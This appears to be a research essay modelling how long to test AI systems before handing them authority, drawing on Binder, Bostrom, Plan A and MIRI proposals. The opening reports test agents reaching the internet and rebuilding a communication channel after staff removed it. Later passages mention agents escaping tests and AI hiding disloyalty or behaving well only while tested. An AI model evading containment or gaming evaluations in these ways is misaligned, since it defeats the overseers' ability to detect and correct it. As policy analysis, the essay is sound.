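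Decision-makers may also fail to act on a result someone has noticed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 didn't grasp what this meant. Staff closed the gaps they knew about, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests, but the agents had rebuilt the board by July 8.

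In that case the warning didn't reach the right people, but people who receive a warning can also have reasons to disregard it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the new technology too early because they suffer only part of the damage it could do. A company that hands authority to its AI systems would be in the same position, since it would gain most of the commercial advantage while everyone shared the risk. Its managers might sincerely read an ambiguous result as a good one.

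OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default, so staff have to justify carrying on. A government could apply the same principle to a handoff by letting each grant of authority expire unless officials renew it. The rule is fairly easy to follow for an experiment, which OpenAI can stop without disrupting anyone outside the company. It would be much harder once ministries, hospitals or an army relied on the AI system every day, and by then a missed warning would also be far more dangerous.

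## Weighing the cost of delay against the value of learning

How long people should test an AI system before trusting it depends mainly on how fast their work lowers the step risk and on how high the hazard rate is in the meantime. In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of this trade-off that Bostrom describes as minimalist. Binder applied it to the decision to deploy a superintelligent system, but it also gives a rule for when to make a one-time handoff.

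### When to stop waiting

Suppose a one-time handoff would carry a step risk of p₀ today, and safety work lowers that risk at a steady rate λ (lambda), so that after t years it is p₀ × exp(−λt). The hazard rate h stays constant during the wait. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the handoff:

survival = exp(−ht) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−λt))

Let p be the step risk at some point during the wait. If the project waits a little longer, the step risk falls at a rate of λp, which is the benefit. The cost is h × (1 − p), because a catastrophe during the wait only makes a difference if the handoff would have succeeded. The project should keep waiting as long as the benefit is larger. The two are equal, and the project should hand over, when:

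p = h / (λ + h)

The time it takes to reach that point is:

t = (1/λ) × ln(p₀ × (λ + h) / h)

If the step risk is already below h / (λ + h), the project shouldn't wait. Binder's condition is more general because it doesn't require the risk to fall at a steady rate. Under it, waiting is worthwhile as long as the annual percentage growth in the chance of a successful handoff exceeds the hazard rate.

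The table applies the rule to the government that could hand over today with a step risk of 30%.

| Learning rate λ | Hazard rate h | Step risk halves in | Hand over when step risk is | Best wait | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 6.9 years | 33% or less | none | 70% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 3.5 years | 20% | 2.0 years | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 years | 9.1% | 2.4 years | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 8 months | 4.8% | 1.8 years | 87% |
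| 5 | 5% | 7 weeks | 1.0% | 8 months | 96% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.4 years | 23% | 6 months | 71% |

With λ at 0.5, the 2.4-year wait carries an 11% chance of catastrophe but cuts the step risk by 21 percentage points. Overall, waiting raises the chance of survival from 70% to 81%.

Both very slow and very fast learning favor an early handoff. When λ is 0.1, waiting a year lowers the step risk by less than three percentage points but exposes the world to an almost 5% risk from outside dangers, so the government does better to hand over now. When λ is 5, the government learns nearly everything worth knowing in eight months and has little reason to wait longer. In this example, the rule justifies waiting at most 2.5 years, when λ is about 0.35, which is less than half the length of a six-year handoff.

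The government doesn't have to get the date exactly right. With λ at 0.5 and a hazard rate of 5%, any wait between 18 months and three and a half years comes within about one percentage point of the best result. Misjudging the hazard rate does more harm. If the government waits 2.4 years because it believes the rate is 5%, but the rate is really 15%, its chance of survival is 64%, which is worse than if it had handed over immediately.

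Survival under the rule depends only on the ratio of λ to h, so halving the hazard rate raises survival as much as doubling the speed of learning does. Either change raises it from 81% to 87%. But halving the hazard rate lengthens the best wait to 3.7 years, while doubling the speed of learning shortens it to 1.8 years.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule assumes that a handoff is the only way to end the danger. Suppose the step risk were 95%, nobody could lower it, and the hazard rate were a constant 5% a year. Under the rule, it would still be best to hand over at once, because a catastrophe would otherwise be certain eventually. But if governments could agree on a treaty that ended the danger after ten years, waiting for it would give a 61% chance of survival, compared with 5% for the handoff. Anyone who uses the rule to justify such a risky handoff therefore has to show that there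 is no other way to end the danger.

It can also mislead when the pace of learning changes. Suppose λ is 0.1 this year, but researchers expect a new testing method to raise it to 2 next year. If the government considered only this year's progress, it would hand over now, with a 70% chance of survival. Waiting a little over two years would raise that chance to 87%. A similar problem arose in Houlden (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, which added the option of pausing for safety work to economist Chad Jones's model of AI and growth. Houlden reported in August 2025 that the original code had stopped at local optima. The corrected code showed that pausing was best in some cases.

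Some of the step risk may not respond to safety work at all. Suppose 10 of the 30 percentage points come from disloyalty that the AI systems hide perfectly, and the rest falls at λ = 0.5. The best wait then drops from 2.4 years to 1.8, and the chance of survival drops from 81% to 75%. The project is in a worse position but has less reason to wait, because waiting reduces only part of the risk.

Different actors will also apply the rule differently. As Binder pointed out, a government that expects to lose a war may count its own destruction as part of the hazard rate, h. With h at 15%, it would accept a step risk of 23%, while a government with h at 5% would wait until the risk fell to 9%. Sharing safety methods could then backfire. If a new method lowered the step risk from 30% to 20%, the first government would go ahead at once, at more than twice the risk the second would accept.

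*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds competition between developers to a similar model of learning. In its model, more research time raises the chance of building aligned AI, with diminishing returns, but a developer that waits may lose the race. The waiting rule describes what would be best for a single decision-maker, and developers who fear one another may all hand over to AI sooner.

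### Three ways to hand over

The government can hand over everything today, wait and then hand over everything, or hand over in stages. In the earlier comparison, a staged handoff had to beat the 70% survival of an immediate transfer. If the government can also wait and learn at λ = 0.5, a staged handoff has to beat 81%.

| Plan | Chance of surviving the wait | Total step risk | Overall survival |
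|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over today | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Test for 2.4 years, then hand over once | 89% | 9.1% | 81% |
| Staged over six years, case B (falling hazard) | 84% | must be below 4.4% to win | at most 84% |
| Staged over six years, case A (constant hazard) | 74% | cannot win | at most 74% |
| Staged over six years, case C (rising hazard) | 68% | cannot win | at most 68% |

In case B, staging previously came out ahead as long as its total step risk stayed below 17%. Compared with a delayed one-time handoff, that limit drops to 4.4%, or about 1.5% for each of the three transfers. In case A, staging is worse than the delayed handoff even if the transfers carry no risk.

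Staging could bring the total step risk close to 4.4%, since safety work continues between transfers. Suppose the government makes its transfers after two, four and six years, and each carries a third of the risk of a complete handoff at that date. The total step risk is about 5.5%, and survival in case B is 80%, slightly below the delayed transfer. If the government instead hands over a tenth of the authority first, then three tenths, then the remaining six tenths, and risk is proportional to authority, the total falls to 3.2% and survival rises to 82%. But this assumes that a tenth of the authority is enough to halve the hazard rate. Shorter stages also help. With three equal transfers a year apart and the same falling hazard rates, survival is 81%, slightly better than the delayed one-time handoff.

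These differences are too small to settle which plan is better, but the comparison shows that the case for staging depends on AI systems with partial authority reducing the danger. If they don't, as in case A, six years of learning isn't worth the exposure, and the government should test its systems for a couple of years and then hand over authority all at once. The value of learning may therefore be a reason to test before a single transfer rather than to transfer authority in parts.

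That conclusion depends on how much people can learn without granting AI authority. If tests lower the step risk only at λ = 0.1, waiting is no better than transferring authority immediately, and staging in case B can again have a total step risk of up to 17% and still be worthwhile. A staged handoff would then be attractive if real use taught people things that tests could not.

Neither plan does much about a fault that no one can detect beforehand. With the 10-point risk of hidden disloyalty included, the delayed transfer gives 75%, so staging in case B is better if its total step risk is below about 11%. But the staged handoff would face the same 10% risk when the hidden systems gained enough power to act, so all its other risks could add up to barely more than one point.

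### Bostrom's models of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence much like the handoff in the waiting rule. His first timing model uses the death rate from all causes as its hazard rate. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. His formula for the best launch date is the formula for t above with a small correction for the mortality that remains after launch.

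The best wait is longest when safety work cuts risk at an intermediate rate. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, Bostrom finds that launching at once is best when safety work cuts that risk by only 1% a year. At 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months. At 50% it is 2.6 years, and at 99% it drops back to 9.5 months.

In a later version, the pace of safety work changes over time. Before anyone has a system capable enough to launch, researchers can study only weaker ones, and Bostrom assumes the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. After developers build the system but before they deploy it, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. After these easy gains, progress slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years and 2% a year from then on. Bostrom chose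 all of these rates for illustration.

In many cases the best pause ends when safety progress slows. For example, suppose a capable system is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. The best pause once the system exists is about four months if launching at today's level of safety would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk. It can even be worth speeding up development beforehand so that the period of fast safety progress starts sooner. Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" describes this approach of developing quickly and then pausing before launch.

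At the same rates of progress, the government with a 30% step risk and a 5% hazard rate does best to wait 1.3 years, which gives it a 79% chance of survival. The first four months raise that chance from 70% to 78%, and the following year adds only about one percentage point. If learning does come in an early burst like this, a short pause before a handoff is easy to justify, but a long series of stages needs some other justification.

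Gan reaches a different conclusion about when to pause. In Gan's model, the value of a month's pause equals the fraction by which the month's research lowers all later danger, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger incurred during the pause. At the start of the 18-month advance, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of an accumulated hazard of 1.39, for a net saving of 0.117. The saving shrinks as the advance goes on, and after month 15.9 a pause adds more danger than it removes.

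The late pause that Bostrom favors happens before anyone deploys the system, so the system adds no danger while researchers study it. In Gan's model, the most advanced system is already in use, so a late pause keeps a dangerous system running. Gan also considers a case where research becomes three times as productive by the end of the advance, but half of the knowledge goes out of date. A year-long pause then works best if it begins after about nine months, leaving a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if it begins at the start. A project can therefore wait for a more informative system without losing much, as long as it studies the system before giving it access to the outside world.

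### When the danger rises during the pause

The background danger may change once powerful systems exist. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, because specialized AI could help people make biological weapons or bring on a major war, while new medicines would take years to pass clinical trials and reach most patients.

Bostrom tests what happens if mortality doubles to 5% a year as soon as a capable system is available. In the scenario where that system is five years away, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% falls from 3 years to 1.3. The best pauses for initial risks of 20% and 50% don't change, because they already end when the fast learning ends. Higher mortality therefore cuts off the part of a pause when learning is slow first. For a handoff, this favors doing the most informative tests early, so that people don't have to skip them if conditions in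 the outside world get worse.

If mortality instead fell to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause for the 80% case would lengthen to 6.3 years. Even then people wouldn't wait forever, because Bostrom assumes that life after a launch would be twice as good and discounts benefits in the distant future.

### Letting the tests decide

Bostrom's most elaborate model replaces the launch date with a policy that depends on test results. The new system's initial risk is unknown and could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. After each result, the decision-maker updates their estimate of the risk and either launches or keeps working.

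In the scenario with a five-year lead-up, Bostrom finds an average pause of about seven months if the system's true starting risk is 5%, and 4.8 years if it is 80%. Without tests, the decision-maker would have to choose one pause for both, and the best would be 1.5 years. Tests lengthen the average pause to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly increase the risk at launch, because the decision-maker no longer delays fairly safe systems as long as dangerous ones.

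These tests are crude, and the model leaves out systems that hide their faults and officials who ignore the results. Each test a system passes brings its launch closer, so a system that behaved well only during tests would be launched sooner.

The policy resembles a staged handoff in that each decision depends on earlier results. But nobody in the model grants the AI systems any authority until the launch, so people can have much of the flexibility of a staged handoff while keeping a single transfer. They lose whatever knowledge or protection they could have gained from putting the AI systems to work before then.

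### Whose survival counts

Bostrom's results depend on his choice to consider only the interests of people alive today. In the simplest comparison, between launching now and never launching, a launch raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. A commenter on the paper pointed out that this framework treats a 20% chance of killing everybody as equivalent to the certain death of 20% of the population. Someone who cares about future generations would consider the first far worse, because humanity would survive the second.

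If the aim is to protect humanity's whole future, the hazard rate should exclude ordinary deaths. Suppose the only outside risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the initial step risk is 30%, and safety work lowers that step risk at λ = 0.1. The best delay for future generations is then about 34 years, by which time the step risk has fallen to 1%, compared with about 4 years if only the life expectancy of people alive today counts. Bostrom notes that his earlier work similarly concluded that even very long delays can be best for future generations if they lower existential risk.

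During an acute risk period, people who care only about the living and people who care about the distant future are much closer on how long to wait. With an existential hazard rate of 5% and λ at 0.5, the best wait for humanity's survival is 2.4 years. Adding the 2.5% a year that people lose to ordinary causes shortens it to 1.7 years. When advanced AI already threatens everyone, both groups have much the same reasons to end the danger soon. They disagree sharply about waiting only if the world is fairly safe in the meantime.

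How long to wait also depends on attitudes to risk. Bostrom finds that a moderate aversion to gambling with one's remaining years lengthens the best wait somewhat, but rarely by much. *The Economics of p(doom)* applies risk aversion to economic growth rather than length of life. It finds that, with much stronger risk aversion than Bostrom considers, a planner would accept almost no chance of immediate extinction in return for much faster growth. The planner would accept considerably more if risk aversion were weaker. Much of the willingness to launch early therefore comes from treating a very long or very rich future as worth a correspondingly large risk.

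Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom's restriction lets him disown the policy his calculations seem to favor, and that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complex moral view, so it is worth working out what they imply on their own.

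The objection about consent also applies to the waiting rule. The rule gives the date with the highest chance of survival, but it doesn't establish that a government may take a 9% risk with everyone's lives. If people need several years to debate and approve a handoff, those years count toward the wait, and safety researchers can use them.

### Fixed dates and conditional policies

Nobody knows λ or h in advance, which makes any fixed schedule hard to defend. Suppose safety work could be slow (λ = 0.1) or fast (λ = 1), and the hazard rate could be 1% or 15%. For an initial step risk of 30%, the best wait and the resulting chance of survival are:

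| | Hazard rate 1% | Hazard rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning (λ = 0.1) | 11.9 years, 81% | no wait, 70% |
| Fast learning (λ = 1) | 3.4 years, 96% | 10 months, 77% |

If the four combinations are equally likely and the government has to choose one date now, it should wait about 14 months, which gives an average chance of survival of 75%. If it could find out which combination it faced and choose the date accordingly, the average would be 81%. A real government would gain less than six percentage points, because finding out would take time and some of its conclusions would be wrong, especially about the hazard rate.

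*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a firm that learns about a dangerous technology both by using more of it and by waiting. Using more of it is risky because the firm can't undo it, but waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. Holding back now lets the firm stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. The best rule for a regulator in this model is a speed limit that adapts to what people have learned, and it works even if the regulator doesn't know exactly how the firm learns.

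But a conditional policy may take far longer than expected. Gan compares rules that fix how a laboratory uses its computing power with a ceiling on the monthly hazard. Fixed rules produce the same dates however well safety research works, so all the uncertainty is about the level of risk. Under a ceiling, much of it is about the length of the delay. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the ceiling delays development by up to 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

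A developer with a year's lead can't take 52 months, so it may not be able to promise both a low risk and a short delay. In Gan's scenario, no rule lets the developer keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. If it is at least 69% as productive, the developer can keep both by spending a year on safety research alone and then developing its systems at the usual pace, using growth in its computing power to continue the safety work. But customers get no service until that development is finished.

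Some decisions are safer to fix in advance than others. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that committing to constant shares of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works has little downside in the cases tested, unless that research also makes AI more capable. A project preparing a handoff might therefore commit early to how much effort it will devote to safety, but let the date of the handoff depend on results.

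People can also abuse a flexible date. Bostrom describes how decision-makers might keep putting off a launch because the immediate risk always seems too frightening. Competition would probably stop this when several developers are close together, but a single dominant project or an international body could delay indefinitely. To guard against this, a government could set a deadline for reviewing its decision. At the review, officials would have to publish their current estimates of λ, h and the remaining step risk. If they wanted to keep waiting, they would also have to explain what they expected to learn and how long it would take.

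## Reducing the danger during a staged handoff by other means

The waiting rule treats the hazard rate as fixed, but governments and companies can lower it without handing any authority to AI systems. If they cut it from 5% to 1% a year, the chance of surviving a six-year wait rises from 74% to 94%. A long handoff is then not very dangerous, and the argument against it is much weaker.

However, a safer world makes any kind of waiting less risky, including waiting to hand over all at once. Suppose the hazard rate is 1%, the step risk starts at 30%, and safety work lowers it at λ = 0.5. The government would then do best to test its systems for about five and a half years and hand over once, with a 93% chance of survival. Three equal transfers, after two, four and six years, give 89%. Lowering the outside danger answers the claim that people must hurry, but they would still need another reason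 to prefer stages, such as what they can learn only from real use.

### The deal in Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the plan rests on four principles: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible in case the deal breaks down.

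In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect. The plan estimates that this would account for about 98.5% of chips. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level spend years on alignment research inside guarded data centers, while AI systems from other companies and countries watch them.

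Once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. AI systems would control the nuclear missiles, for instance, and could refuse an unjustified launch, but human leaders would still make ordinary policy. This is a large trust handoff and a fairly small decision handoff. Until that handoff, the deal is the main thing limiting the danger.

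The deal mainly reduces racing. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as arms control, which lets each country take its time without worrying that the other will cut corners. It also reduces misuse, because the plan bans open-weight models and keeps powerful systems where inspectors can watch them. Transparency exposes unsafe practices and removes much of the reward for secret discoveries, but it also gives any hidden project the latest algorithms. The plan therefore calls for most progress to come from larger computers, which are harder to hide or copy.

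Alexander expects the protection to last a decade or two. Arms control treaties lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, after somewhat more than ten years. As chips and algorithms improve, a university laboratory might eventually train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not reliably find it.

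A six-year handoff would easily fit into that period, but the period itself isn't assured. The authors estimate a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### MIRI's halt and off switch

MIRI's researchers want governments to stop for longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

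The coalition would also restrict research on AI algorithms. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. If that continued for six years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a system that would have needed about 700 times as much computing power six years earlier. Plan A calls for publishing such research, while MIRI's agreement tries to prevent it.

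The agreement would last until alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes halting dangerous AI development from building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments halt it whenever they decided to. Governments could build the off switch while still disagreeing about whether to use it. It would be useful in a staged handoff even if nobody ever called a general halt, because a government that saw a bad result in one stage could stop rivals from racing ahead while it fixed the problem.

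A full halt would postpone most of a handoff, since developers couldn't build the more capable systems that the later stages require. It would stop new dangers from appearing but do little about open-weight models already in circulation. Scher and colleagues concede that limits on training are not enough once existing systems can cause catastrophic harm.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues against a permanent halt because it would probably fall apart within years or decades, and because a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people doing alignment research with AI would probably reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt.

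### If the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, a co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a deal that breaks down could leave the world in more danger than no deal. Plan A holds back software while computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

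The main proposal for reducing the danger is a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centers, and the world would return to roughly where it was before the deal.

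Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own in return, along with the factories and robots that depend on them. The rival might already have copied its best system to a safe location. Leaders who hesitated for a few days could act too late. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but the start of an intelligence explosion would have no equally clear signal. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling smaller disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but transparency and mutual deterrence would still be a significant improvement on the present situation.

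That reply seems right for a deal that fails early. Another author estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance, with wide uncertainty, that such a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years. If the chance of collapse is constant, that is about 9% a year. Suppose the deal lowers the hazard rate from 5% to 1% a year while it lasts, and the rate jumps to 10% after it collapses. The chance of surviving six years is then 84%, compared with 74% without a deal. The deal would do more harm than good over those six years only if the rate after a collapse exceeded about 24% a year. But if a late collapse could lead to superintelligence within a day, a rate that high seems plausible.

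Davidson leans toward limiting computing power first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies had come to rely on. *Additional research for Plan A* takes up this idea and suggests writing out a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power. The drawbacks are that software is easier for a secret project to steal, and that AI systems which gain ability from better software may reason in ways people can't read.

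### An early but narrow mandate for AI systems

Governments could also give AI systems a few protective jobs early and leave wider authority for later. The systems might check data centers for treaty violations, repair critical software, or screen DNA orders. They would have no say over national policy and no role in designing their successors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on defensive uses of AI and on technology for verifying agreements, and these early jobs could build on both.

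Plan A already depends on something similar. In the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a co-author says that most training data would be stored in a database that only AI systems could fully audit. A rival government could learn whether the data was safe without seeing it.

This arrangement keeps the most convincing part of the argument for speed, which is that every year without protection adds to the danger. Suppose a six-year handoff starts with an annual hazard rate of 5%, and a protective mandate halves it. The chance of surviving the six years is 82% if the mandate begins after two years and 85% if it begins after six months. Starting early is worthwhile as long as haste adds less than about a 3.7% chance of catastrophic failure. That condition seems fairly easy to meet for systems that only report violations and propose repairs.

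With a narrow protective mandate, people do not have to transfer everything at once. A one-time handoff brings the protection and the largest step risk on the same day. Under a narrow mandate, people get some of the protection while they still know little about the systems, and take the largest risk when they know more. This depends on protective work requiring much less power than stabilizing the world, which is plausible for patching software but doubtful for stopping a determined state.

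A narrow mandate can also give an AI system enormous power. Davidson suggests that governments could make the threat against data centers credible by programming very reliable AI systems to bomb them after a violation, without human approval. Nobody could undo such a system's mistakes. If it raised one false alarm every 10,000 days on average, there would be about a 31% chance of a mistaken attack within ten years. A system that only alerts both governments could make the same error with much less harm, but their leaders might then hesitate after a real violation, which is the problem Davidson wanted to solve.

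The protection would last only while the defenders' systems stayed ahead of the attackers'. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. An early mandate would do little against such a technology, or against a developer whose data centers it didn't cover. Officials might also widen the mandate one exception at a time and drift into a much larger handoff.

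### Pivotal processes

Critch objects to a company planning to stop all its rivals, but he argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions could end the danger together. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it.

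He thinks the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. Rivals have less reason to fear it, and no laboratory needs to recruit people who are willing to attack other companies. It would therefore reduce both the danger from rogue systems and the fear that drives racing and first strikes.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than a pivotal act only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter pointed out that software complex enough to recognize rogue AI would probably be complex enough to hack. These problems are serious for the pulse devices, which someone would eventually need the authority to fire across borders, but they matter much less for the secure internet, which each country could build for its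 own reasons.

The reliability of a shared process also depends on its design. If ten institutions each have an independent 90% chance of finishing their part on time, there is only a 35% chance that all of them do. If any eight parts are enough, the chance of success is 93%. A process like this suits a staged handoff best when each part lowers the danger on its own, because people then benefit as soon as the first country acts.

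### Powers that governments already have

Some governments can act without a new treaty. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €50 billion that expected to win the race might pay the maximum fine of €1.5 billion, but it would find losing the European market harder to ignore.

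These powers mostly reduce the danger from models that companies sell. They could discourage careless releases, and they will last as long as the law does. They cover less of what happens inside the laboratories where a handoff would probably begin. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers even tests in which agents escaped and hacked other systems.

Plan A argues that the US president can already commandeer an AI company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, or block its models with export controls. A commenter objected that using these powers would use up a great deal of political capital and that the government might lose in court.

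Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of his proposals would require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. He expects this to slow China as well, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If so, American rules could gain more than the six months that Scher and colleagues expect from a pause, because Chinese companies might catch up and then slow down. But in Gan's model, halving a laboratory's research share gains only about four months, so such a rule alone would probably not provide enough time for a long handoff.

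Governments could also abuse stronger state powers. Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A who works at an AI company, objected that its inspection system is designed to detect cheating, not to prevent governments from abusing the system. Plan A's authors replied that the American government can already look inside data centers, and that their plan would let the public and other countries see the same things. That would make some abuses harder to hide, but it would not by itself stop a government that no longer cared whether others saw them.

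### The chances that an early failure destroys

None of these measures is likely enough to rely on, but they and the possibility that a reckless rival fails give the world some chance of becoming safer before a handoff is complete. A fatal handoff eliminates whatever remains of that chance, so an early failure is worse than a late one.

The waiting rule can take this into account. Let g be the chance per year that something other than the handoff ends the danger. Waiting then has a second benefit besides learning, and the project should hand over when:

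p = h / (λ + g + h)

A chance of rescue therefore affects the decision in the same way as faster learning. With a 30% initial step risk, a 5% hazard rate and slow learning (λ = 0.1), the best choice under the original rule was to hand over immediately, with a 70% chance of survival. If g is 2%, the best wait is only about ten weeks. If g is 10%, it is four years, and the chance of survival rises to 74%. With faster learning (λ = 0.5), even a g of 10% lengthens the wait only from 2.4 years to 2.7, because the project already has a good reason to wait.

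A g of 10% is probably too hopeful, given how unlikely Plan A considers its own deal. If it were right, though, a project that caused a catastrophe in its second year would have lost a 30% chance that something else would end the danger by the sixth. This affects the order of the stages as well as the date of a single transfer. A project that expects outside help should begin with steps whose failure people would survive, and leave any step that could be fatal until late in the handoff, when there is less to gain from waiting longer.
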